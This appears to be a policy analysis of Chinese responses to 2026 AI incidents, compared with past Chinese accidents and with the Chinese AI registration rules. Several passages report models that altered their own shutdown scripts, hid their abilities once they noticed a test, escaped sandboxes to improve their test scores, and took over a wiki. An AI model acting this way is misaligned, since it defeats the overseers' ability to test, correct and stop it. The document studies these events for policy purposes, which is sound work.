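The table below pairs incidents with Chinese actions that followed within six months. For each pair, it gives three kinds of evidence on whether the incident caused the action: whether the actor cited the incident, whether the action fits the harm, and whether the actor had already planned the action.

| Incident | Chinese action | Cited? | Fits the harm? | Planned earlier? |
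|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw security flaws, early 2026 | Official warnings and a draft safety guide, from March | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Alleged Claude Code backdoor, early July | Warning to uninstall or update, 8 July | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| American models leave tests, 21 July to early August | Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights, 14 August | No, it cited hacking ability | Partly | Unclear |
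| Same | Cyberspace regulator warns of extreme loss of control, 1 September | Yes | Yes | The briefing yes, the example no |
| Same | TC260 issues its Framework 3.0, 14 September | Yes, without company names | Yes | Yes, as an annual update |
| Same | ByteDance's Seed lab sets up a safety department, October | No known statement | Yes | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 leaves a test, reported 7 August | Moonshot removes hacking data from training, October | No known statement | Poorly | Unknown |
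| German wiki takeover, public by September | State Security warns the public, 17 September | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

Timing alone is weak evidence that AI incidents lead to safety work in China. If Chinese agencies and developers took visible steps on AI safety at random times, averaging one every three months, there would be an 86% chance of a step in the six months after any incident, even one that nobody in China had heard of. Steps were much more frequent than that in 2026, so nearly every incident was bound to be followed by one.

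TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most interesting row because its results differ from check to check. The framework describes models that altered their own shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities once they noticed a test, and models that broke through isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example closely matches what OpenAI had disclosed eight weeks earlier.

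But a new edition was coming anyway, since TC260 had published version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had also already found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0. The July incidents probably gave officials a vivid example, and perhaps some urgency, for a document they would have published anyway.

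In CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng instead attributed the new edition's emphasis on agents to a leap in capability since late 2025, as models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The framework is not binding, though Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick. So even if the incidents did change the text, companies would still have to act on it before safety spending rose.

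China's top leaders had also expressed concern before the July disclosures. Li Qiang's warning came in June. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Concordia AI reported his attendance on 17 July, four days before OpenAI's admission. DigiChina cautions that Xi may not have meant "loss of control" in the sense AI safety researchers use.

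The company rows are weaker evidence still. Zhipu said it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Moonshot's removal of hacking data doesn't fit Kimi K3's escape well. If a loose network setting let the model out, the obvious remedies are a properly sealed test environment and training that discourages cheating. ByteDance's new department does fit the July incidents, since its job includes alignment, but so far the only evidence of a link is the timing.

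The measures with the clearest link to an incident are therefore the cheapest. A ministry can write a warning in a few days, while a department like ByteDance's costs millions of dollars a year. There is no good evidence that an incident prompted ByteDance to set up its department.

### Incidents and capability rise together

Concordia's Brian Tse gave three reasons why AI had moved up Beijing's list of priorities: recent jumps in capability, "high-profile incidents acting as 'warning shots'", and the automation of AI development. The first two are hard to separate because stronger models cause more incidents.

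Safety work can grow alongside incidents without being a response to them, as an invented example shows. A company runs 1,000 agent tests a year. The agent tries to break out in 10% of them, and 1% of those attempts succeed, so the company can expect one escape. The next year it runs 2,000 tests with a better model, which tries just as often but succeeds in 3% of attempts, so it can expect six. If the company also doubles its safety staff, the escapes may be the reason, but managers might have made the same decision after seeing the new model's hacking scores, without knowing about any escape.

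Two of the September warnings help to separate the effect of stronger models from the effect of incidents. Chen Yixin's article discussed capability and cited no incident, so better models can evidently alarm Chinese officials by themselves. The ministry's warning about the German wiki, by contrast, followed publicity about an incident rather than any change in the agents' abilities. The agents took over the wiki in May and June, but the ministry warned the public only in September, after the story had attracted wide attention.

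If publicity drives the response, disclosure matters as much as the incidents. The ministry complained that the companies had noticed the abnormal activity within weeks but issued no specific public warning, and that similar behaviour reportedly resurfaced on another site. Thorbecke argues for direct channels for American and Chinese companies to share safety information. With such channels, Chinese developers might have learned of the activity three months earlier.

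Comparing companies is another way to separate the causes. Moonshot and Zhipu had models of broadly similar ability that summer, but only Moonshot had a publicly reported escape. If a company's own incident mattered a great deal, Moonshot should have reacted sooner or more strongly than Zhipu. A week after the news about Kimi K3, Zhipu delayed the release of its weights, while Moonshot announced its main precaution in October. Two companies are far too few to settle the question, and both had watched the American incidents, but this comparison does not support the idea that a company's own incident has a large extra effect.

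### A warning or a rival's failure

Chinese officials and state media have treated the American escapes both as marketing and as a reason to regulate AI, often in the same piece. Xinhua's August analysis quoted a British academic who said OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it", and noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". It then called for stronger safety regulation. Beijing Review wrote about the Hugging Face breach without sarcasm, as proof of a gap in the governance of agents.

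At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity bureau, cited models that had got round sandboxes and attacked real systems, and said the risk of extreme loss of control required great vigilance. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) also reports her last point, that certain countries were producing false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology.

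Wang's two points together would let officials believe bad news about American models and doubt bad news about Chinese ones. American companies disclosed their own models' escapes, so nobody had to trust a foreign tester. The public learned of Kimi K3's escape from an American firm's findings, which an official could more easily dismiss. There is no sign that officials rejected this report. But if they treat foreign tests as smears, the incidents most relevant to Chinese developers will have the least effect on officials.

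A foreign incident can also work against safety by rewarding developers whose models refuse fewer requests. After the break-in, Hugging Face turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because the leading American models couldn't distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's and refused to help. *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) describes this as a boost for Chinese open models and quotes Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue calling for "more powerful models without restrictions". A developer could reasonably conclude that customers want fewer refusals. Three weeks later, Zhipu still delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so the praise did not stop it from taking some care.

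Domestic incidents are less open to this interpretation. The OpenClaw warnings dealt with practical problems, as does most of a 90-page TC260 report on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the report lists 11 threats and ways to reduce each, and concentrates on everyday dangers such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control.

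The response to domestic incidents has thus focused on the harm that occurred, which so far has mostly been theft, fraud and leaks. Incidents that target Chinese services can also originate abroad. In September a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could have compromised millions of WeChat accounts. This gave WeChat's owner, Tencent, an unusually direct reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking. But Tencent had already previewed its Hy4 model in August, so the worm is unlikely to be why it limited that model's cybersecurity data.

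Chinese regulators can be much stricter when people die. OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025) records that they delayed mass production and let only two carmakers continue testing, under tight restrictions. No frontier model is known to have caused comparable harm in China.

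## How has China responded to accidents in other technologies?

China has not yet had a frontier AI disaster, so the incidents of 2026 can't show how its government would react to one. Accidents in other technologies can help forecast that reaction. In five of the six cases below, the central government acted within days or weeks of the news. In most of them, lasting rules took effect within about two years. The government usually restricted an activity or punished people. It committed large sums to safety in only two cases, coal mining and nuclear power.

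### What makes an accident change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a neglected problem onto a government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later gave it the stricter definition that most researchers use. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that a potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. It affects a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. For a short period afterwards, people who already have a solution can propose it for the problem everyone is discussing. This policy window closes as attention fades and the drawbacks of acting become clear.

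Birkland calls disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Many bring more news coverage but no reform. DeLeo and colleagues find that one-off events seldom create an opportunity for policy change by themselves, and that experience usually has to accumulate first. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a 2019 conference draft that revised the earlier theory, Birkland concluded that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but doesn't create new policy alone.

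Birkland developed the theory mainly from American disasters. Wu (2018), in *Dynamics of policy change in authoritarian countries*, tested similar ideas on four national reforms in China and found that their outcomes depended on how much pressure built up and how strong the opposing interests were. In three cases the pressure came from events that the media made famous.

The fourth reform, of rural health insurance, had no such event. Public health researchers documented the problem for 18 years without changing leaders' minds. In late 2001, the health minister sent a short personal letter to President Jiang Zemin, a former colleague, and a senior planning official raised the subject at a top-level meeting. Reform began almost at once. Wu calls this route "elite advocacy".

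### Tainted milk

Sanlu, then China's largest producer of milk powder, received its first complaint about babies' kidney problems in December 2007, according to *Food safety standards improved after a crisis that tarnished the nation’s image* (Ng, 2009). The public found out in September 2008, just after the Beijing Olympics. Farmers and middlemen had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to raw milk to make it appear higher in protein. At least six babies died and 300,000 children had kidney problems. Ng blames the delay partly on executives and officials who wanted to avoid a scandal around the Games.

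The government moved quickly once the news was out. *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (Zhao and Lim, 2008) was already describing nationwide inspections on 29 September. Wu reports that inspectors found melamine in the products of 21 of the 109 dairy companies they tested, including two other very large companies. A court sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison, and the state executed a farmer and a supplier, according to Quartz's *Ten years after China's infant milk tragedy*. The Food Safety Law took effect in June 2009, and Food Quality & Safety reports that the government also created a cabinet-level food safety commission.

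Although the new law came within nine months of the disaster, the legislature had begun considering a draft in December 2007. The scandal made the law more urgent and probably stricter. This pattern fits Birkland's later view that events speed up existing trends, and it resembles what happened in 2026, when TC260 added the American AI escapes to a framework it was already updating.

In 2010 the health ministry also lowered the minimum protein content in the dairy standard from 2.95 to 2.8 grams per 100 grams. The old minimum dated from 1986, and many farmers had a reason to cheat because they could not meet it. Large dairy companies stood to gain from the change at the expense of small local ones, so the industry never united against it. Wu thinks this is why the reform went through quickly.

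The industry also lost customers. Chinese purchases of foreign baby formula rose from 120,600 tons in 2008 to almost 600,000 in 2009, according to Food Safety News' *China's Leaders Learn Melamine Scandal Hurt Badly* (2011). Quartz found parents still avoiding domestic brands ten years later. Surviving dairies therefore had a commercial reason to spend money on safety for years after the inspections.

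An earlier scandal had much less effect. In 2004, counterfeit formula with almost no nutritional value killed at least a dozen babies in the city of Fuyang. Officials arrested sellers and searched shops, but they left overall supervision weak enough for the melamine scandal to happen four years later.

### A reactor accident abroad and a train crash at home

The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Five days later, China's cabinet, the State Council, stopped approving new nuclear plants until it had a safety plan, although nobody in China had been hurt. Work continued on the 25 reactors it had already approved, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*. The Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012) describes China as the only major nuclear power to suspend new approvals.

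Inspectors finished checking the country's nuclear facilities that August (*China responds to Fukushima*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012). The State Council lifted the pause in October 2012 but allowed only a small number of new plants by 2015, all on the coast. Officials had previously talked of as many as 40 projects in the same five-year plan (*China to resume construction of nuclear plants*, Lan, 2012). New plants also had to use third-generation designs, which have stronger built-in protection against a meltdown (*China's emerging nuclear power policy*, World Nuclear News).

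The government's nuclear safety plan estimated that improvements would cost about 80 billion yuan (roughly $13 billion) by 2015, though actual spending may have differed. A foreign accident led to this budget, the largest for safety in any of these cases.

Fukushima slowed reactor construction in China for several years. China had approved 14 reactors in 2008, according to Eco-Business' *Nuclear approvals to be resumed at slower rate*. After Fukushima it approved no wholly new project until 2015, when it allowed two more reactors at a plant in Liaoning. By 2022 it was approving about ten reactors a year. The restrictions on sites and designs lasted longer than the slowdown in approvals.

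The second case is a train collision near Wenzhou on 23 July 2011, four months after Fukushima. A high-speed train ran into another that had stopped, killing 40 people. The government tried to restrict news coverage, but even some state outlets did not fully comply, according to doc.surf's *Wenzhou train collision*. *End of the high-speed myth?*, by Lu, Shen and Zhu, points out that crews buried parts of the wreckage, which investigators could have examined.

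The railway ministry slowed trains on major lines, paused construction and ordered a two-month safety review. By September it had listed nearly 170 problems with its high-speed trains, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology*. The official accident report appeared on 28 December, about three months late. Railway Gazette reported that investigators found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment and held 54 people responsible.

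The railway ministry was already becoming more cautious before the crash. The minister's decision to cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h was reported in April 2011 and came largely from fears that corruption had compromised construction, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). The crash led to further speed cuts, and people sometimes credit it with this earlier one too.

Public doubts lasted longer than the official pause. A South China Morning Post editorial from the following year, *Doubts remain on railway safety*, said that travellers were still reluctant to buy tickets. But trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h in 2017, and in 2022 the People's Daily was again celebrating "Chinese Speed", as Xiao shows in *Conceiving Chinese Speed*. The return to higher speeds shows that the state had delayed its ambition, not abandoned it. It doesn't prove that railway officials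 forgot the lesson, since they had newer trains by then.

### Coal mines

Coal mining is the best evidence that sustained pressure can make a dangerous Chinese industry safer. Official figures put coal-mine deaths at 6,995 in 2002 and 333 in 2018, an average fall of about 17% a year. China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* (2021) reports an official figure of 225 deaths for 2020.

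Much of the improvement in coal mine safety came from closing mines. The number of mines fell from 34,000 in 2000 to 5,700 in 2018, while total capacity almost tripled, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *China's coal mines report steady safety improvement*. The trade journalist Tomlinson reported that officials shut 11,155 small mines in just over two years from mid-2005. The safety agency said small mines accounted for two-thirds of deaths.

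The state also put $1.23 billion from treasury bonds into safety technology and equipment at major state-owned mines over three years. It planned to spend $410 million the next year, equal to the average for those three years, so the budget was large but apparently flat.

Officials' careers also depended on the results. Beijing gave each province yearly "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and exceeding one could block promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that far fewer provinces reported death tolls just above their ceiling than just below it, which suggests that some officials manipulated their figures. But they also found larger declines in deaths in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives too. Safety therefore probably did improve, but by less than the official totals show.

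Concealment remains a problem. In February 2026 an emergency management official said that local authorities frequently withhold accident investigation reports, according to Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026). The report on a fatal 2024 school fire in Henan came out almost two years late.

Three months later, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people. The operator had allegedly kept two sets of maps and monitoring systems, one for regulators and one for actual production. According to *Weak safety may have led to mine blast* (Yang and Zhu, 2026), it hid some working areas behind false doors during inspections. Of the 247 workers underground, 103 carried no positioning card. *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the county's Communist Party chief had inspected the mine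 a few months earlier and soon came under investigation.

The official response was again fast and severe. The State Council had investigators on the scene the day after the explosion, according to Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026). Shanxi later approved 17 new safety rules. Strict inspections and heavy rain helped push national coal output to a new low in July, according to Sxcoal's *Coal Mine Safety*.

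China already had detailed rules for coal mines, though. A ventilation official at another mine told Yang and Zhu that falsified data was the worst danger: "The scariest part is when problems cannot be discovered." He added that regulators can usually detect hidden production from a mine's use of electricity, ventilation and water. AI inspectors would need similar independent evidence, such as logs of which version of a model ran on which chips. Otherwise a developer could show them a version with strong safeguards and release a different one.

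### Gene-edited babies and driver assistance

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, supposedly to protect them from HIV. Nobody had reported any injury to the children, but scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. The science ministry suspended the work within days. Provincial investigators concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents and avoided supervision.

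China had no specific crime to charge He Jiankui with for creating gene-edited babies, so a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. The legislature then passed a new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, which requires research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, human health and ethics. It also amended the Criminal Law, with effect from March 2021, to make implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The government also set up a national science and technology ethics committee, which now has a subgroup on AI.

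This case shows that China can outlaw a dangerous use of a new technology before anyone is visibly hurt. However, this technology was easy to restrict because no major company depended on editing babies' genes and nearly every expert agreed on what to ban.

Driver assistance is harder to restrict, because carmakers compete on it. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering, and the driver and two passengers died. In April the government told carmakers to be clearer about what such systems can do and to stop describing them as self-driving. The Star's *China drafts rules for driver assistance systems to boost safety* (2025) noted that the government had already issued guidelines in February.

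A draft mandatory standard followed in September. Under the draft, if the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel and ignores the warnings, the driver-assistance system must switch itself off for at least 30 minutes, according to Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*. Regulators issued the final standard in mid-2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash.

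The driver-assistance industry kept growing while regulators wrote the rules. The share of new cars sold with driver assistance was 63% in the first seven months of 2025 (Caixin, *China Drafts Rule to Disable Assisted Driving Systems for Inattentive Drivers*, 2025) and 70% in early 2026 (Hunan Today, *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026). Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) describes the final standard as preparation for selling smart vehicles on a large scale. The government seems to have wanted to make the systems safer so that they could be more widely adopted.

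Such a standard can make companies spend money even if the state spends nothing. Cars with driver assistance sold at a rate of about 13 million a year in 2025. If better driver monitoring added 200 yuan to the cost of each, the industry would spend about 2.7 billion yuan a year. The 200 yuan is an assumption, and many cars already had some of the equipment. AI developers could also have to spend more if regulators made them test every major model.

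### Comparing the cases

The table counts the time to a lasting rule from the date the accident became public. For coal, there was no single starting date.

| Case | Origin | Visible victims | First national response | Lasting rule in force | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines, from 2000 | Domestic | Thousands of deaths a year | Gradual | Several, over many years | Enforcement, closures, spending on equipment |
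| Tainted milk, 2008 | Domestic | At least 6 dead, 300,000 ill | Days | 9 months | Enforcement and a new law |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Foreign | None in China | 5 days | About 19 months | Restriction, spending on upgrades |
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Domestic | 40 dead | Days to weeks | No major new law | Temporary restriction, punishment |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Domestic | No known injuries | Days | 27 months | Restriction |
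| Xiaomi crash, 2025 | Domestic | 3 dead | Weeks | 21 months | Restriction |

China has acted quickly even when no one in the country had been visibly hurt, as it did after Fukushima and the gene-editing announcement. In both cases, officials could easily imagine the next accident happening in China, and a ministry or the cabinet could stop the activity with one order.

China did not respond mainly with research in any of the six cases. The nuclear plan came closest, because it moved the industry towards new reactor designs. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious accident would probably bring inspections, release restrictions and mandatory tests well before more funding for research into why models deceive people. Some of these measures would still count as frontier safety investment.

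The cases also make China look more responsive than it is. They are famous partly because rules followed them, and a list of forgotten accidents would contain more failures like the one in Fuyang. Accidents that officials successfully hid would not appear on any list. The cases are therefore better evidence of the kind of response to expect than of its likelihood.

### Many small accidents or one large one?

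Large accidents drew more attention than their share of the harm would suggest. Coal mine accidents in China killed 2,672 people in the first half of 2005, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *State Administration of Work Safety Director Calls for Coal Mine Safety Measures* (2005). An explosion in Liaoning that February killed 214 of them, or 8%. Yet the commission says that this explosion and one that killed 166 miners in Shaanxi three months earlier intensified the government's concern. Similarly, three deaths in a Xiaomi car helped lead to a national standard, though about 60,000 people die on China's roads each year.

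The smaller accidents still mattered because they gave Beijing a number it could set targets for. Coal deaths kept falling even in years without a famous disaster. After one large accident, by contrast, officials can't easily tell whether their new rules are working, because another might not have happened for a decade even without them.

Repeated events can also weaken opposition to reform, as Wu's account of urban demolition shows. In 2007 a couple in Chongqing refused to leave their house, and photographs of it standing alone in a construction pit spread nationwide. The State Council took up reform, but local governments, which earned much of their income from land, helped block two drafts in 2008. In 2009 a woman in Chengdu set herself on fire to resist the demolition of her family's building. The State Council restarted the process within ten days of a petition from five law professors,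 and a new regulation followed in January 2011.

This suggests that a series of AI escapes without victims could matter mostly by giving officials time to draft rules and experts time to agree on them. A large, visible accident would then be much more likely to get those rules adopted.

### Where AI is different

Much of the harm from AI may be too spread out to look like a single event, unlike a mine explosion, which has a date, a place and a list of the dead. Suppose criminals use an open-weight model to defraud 10,000 people of 20,000 yuan each. The total loss is 200 million yuan, but each victim sees only an ordinary fraud, and nobody may learn which model the criminals used. DeLeo and colleagues found that even COVID-19 fitted the theory of focusing events badly, because it developed slowly and lasted so long. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a city's electricity would fit the theory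 much better.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for an AI incident than for a mining accident, where the authorities can blame the mine's owner and the county's party chief. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights, someone abroad removes the safeguards and a third person uses the model in an attack, Chinese authorities may only be able to reach the company. They might respond by restricting the publication of weights, since that is the only step they control.

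In most of the earlier cases, regulators also knew roughly what to require. A laboratory can test milk for melamine, and a camera can check whether a driver is watching the road. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is hiding its intentions, so AI could be the first case in which an accident leads to a large research programme. But officials under pressure to act within days may instead demand existing measures, such as filters and paperwork, even if these do little about the cause.

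The Chinese government paused parts of its high-speed rail and nuclear power programs even though both were strategic priorities, so AI's strategic importance does not rule out a slowdown. Foreign competition is a stronger reason to doubt that a pause would be long or broad. China lost little to rivals by approving fewer reactors for four years, but its best AI models are about three months behind the best public American ones. A six-month halt would increase that gap to about nine months if American progress continued at the same pace. Any pause after an AI accident would therefore probably be short, or apply to one company or one kind of release.

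Market pressure is also likely to be weaker, because parents were protecting their own children, whereas AI misuse mostly harms people other than the customer.

Rural health insurance may be a closer match for loss of control over AI than any of the accidents. Experts have studied the danger for years, most of the public isn't demanding action, and the decisive step may be persuasion by someone the top leaders trust. But Wu notes that nobody with much power opposed the health reform. An adviser who asked for strict limits on AI would have to overcome opposition from some of China's most important companies, but would meet much less resistance if they asked only for research money.

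## What does the Chinese government require, and how much safety work does that produce?

Chinese law requires companies to test and register a chatbot before they offer it to the public. The tests mostly cover politics, discrimination and personal rights. Severe misuse and loss of control are addressed mainly in voluntary frameworks, scholars' proposals and leaders' speeches. The state therefore compels a lot of content security work and very little frontier safety work. It could compel more frontier safety work without a new law, because registration already gives regulators a way to stop a launch.

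### How a company registers a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. The detailed requirements come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the process works roughly like this:

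1. The company checks its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of those questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.
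4. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. The application includes its own assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the keywords and the test questions. The company also explains how it will monitor the service, handle complaints and respond to emergencies.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves. They then pass the case to the national regulator, which publishes a list of registered services.

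The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, damage to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, harm to health |
| Unsuitable answers in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical information |

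None of the 31 items mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that resists shutdown. However, the first group ends with a catch-all for other illegal content, which could cover instructions for making a weapon.

The 2024 document told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in malware and in biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The national standards that followed covered only current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

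The minimum tests take little work. Checking 1,000 answers at two minutes each would take an employee about 33 hours. Companies probably spend much more time cleaning data, maintaining filters and answering officials' questions, and nearly all of that work goes to content security.

Adding frontier risks to the list would not change the cost much. Four new risks with 50 questions each would make the question bank only a tenth longer. Written questions can't show whether an agent would break into a network or interfere with its own shutdown. To find out, engineers have to build a realistic test environment and run the agent in it many times, perhaps for hours each time. Frontier safety spending would rise much more if regulators required such tests.

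The interim measures also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer can run a powerful unreleased agent on its own servers without registering it. The American escapes of July 2026 happened during tests, so a Chinese company could have a similar accident with a model that no regulator had seen.

Still, a regulator could require a loss-of-control test before each launch without creating a new licensing system. Companies already have staff who prepare test reports, and officials already have the power to delay a launch.

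### Three editions of a voluntary framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers the severe risks that registration leaves out, and its three editions have become steadily more concrete about them.

| Edition | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | AI could help with cyberattacks and make biological and chemical weapons easier to build |
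| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and makes preventing loss of control a principle | Discusses catastrophic misuse more fully |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Describes reported cases, and warns that AI has begun to improve itself | Warns that attackers can run complex cyberattacks with plain-language instructions |

According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, reported by The Straits Times, the new principle in version 2.0 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, described version 2.0 as a move from a static list of risks to governing a system throughout its life cycle.

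TC260 wrote in the preface to version 3.0 that AI's self-improvement is speeding up its development, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that development move beyond human control. TC260 also acknowledges in this version that safeguards on open-weight models are weak.

All three editions of the framework are voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment noted that version 2.0 was not binding but might show which technical standards, and possibly regulations, were coming. The Cyberspace Administration did not rush to issue further binding rules after its 2023 rules on generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It has instead kept its influence through the yearly framework. Xinhua listed institutions under the regulator, research institutes and companies among the drafters of version 3.0, so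 developers had some say in their own guidance.

Version 3.0 also calls innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new technology under supervision with some room for mistakes. Its idea of safety is very broad, and it lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A company could therefore spend 100 million yuan on switching to Chinese chips and say it was following the framework, even though none of that money would be frontier safety investment.

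### Which standards could become compulsory?

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The AI clause creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI, so a company could comply without hiring anyone. Concordia AI also concluded that the clause doesn't directly address risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

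Technical standards are more promising. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group in March 2026, and in April it published six priorities for the year, which *AI Safety in China #26* lists:

- grading AI applications by their security risk
- assessing how mature a company's safety capabilities are
- services that imitate human companions
- agent safety
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

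Agent safety and guardrails are the most relevant to frontier safety. A grading system could matter too, if high grades triggered stronger safeguards. Companion services and personal data are largely separate problems.

The working group's second meeting, in Shanghai in May, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If everyone attended both days, the meeting took about 700 working days, or roughly three years of one person's time. Standards work can therefore take up a lot of staff time before any company tests a model, though much of the time at this meeting went to subjects other than frontier safety.

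Most Chinese national standards are only recommendations, but the registration system can make one compulsory in practice, because a company that ignored the security requirements would struggle to get its chatbot approved. A new safety standard for agents would become compulsory in the same way if regulators asked for proof that an agent met it.

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, The Straits Times reported. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Work on blocking a misbehaving agent would count as frontier safety, but developers could also satisfy much of the guidelines with ordinary access controls and confirmation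 buttons.

Concordia AI reported that the regulator's September 2026 warning about loss of control also covered the risks of combining AI with biology. Neither the registration tests nor the six standards priorities include biological misuse, and the warning, which was made at a press conference, doesn't require companies to do any testing.

Courts may also give companies some reason to do safety work. A Supreme People's Court opinion makes the provider of a software-based AI service liable only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary says that the more autonomous the system, the more care developers and providers must take compared with users. A company that sells agents therefore has a reason to test them and keep the records, which could help it show that it wasn't at fault. The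 incentive is weaker for severe misuse, because victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model.

### An AI law that remains under study

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The legislature's later plans were vaguer and suggested that the law was not urgent. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Officials were saying less than this in 2025. But research comes before an official draft, and Sun was speaking to diplomats, not presenting a timetable to the legislature.

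Scholars have been more willing to propose explicit rules. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has published several versions of a model law. In early 2026 it outlined a fourth, which would require developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures against them. The duty would cover catastrophes caused by loss of control and would also apply to agents. A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law, called for safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks throughout a system's life cycle.

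The model law's lead scholar, Zhou Hui, wants legislation to cover AI from design to retirement. According to Concordia AI, Zhou also proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of a dangerous AI technology under strict conditions. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, make a narrower proposal. They think open-source models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They want a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI and tighter control over the spread of the most capable models. This would address a gap in the registration system, which checks online services but not downloaded copies of models.

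### An association without a laboratory

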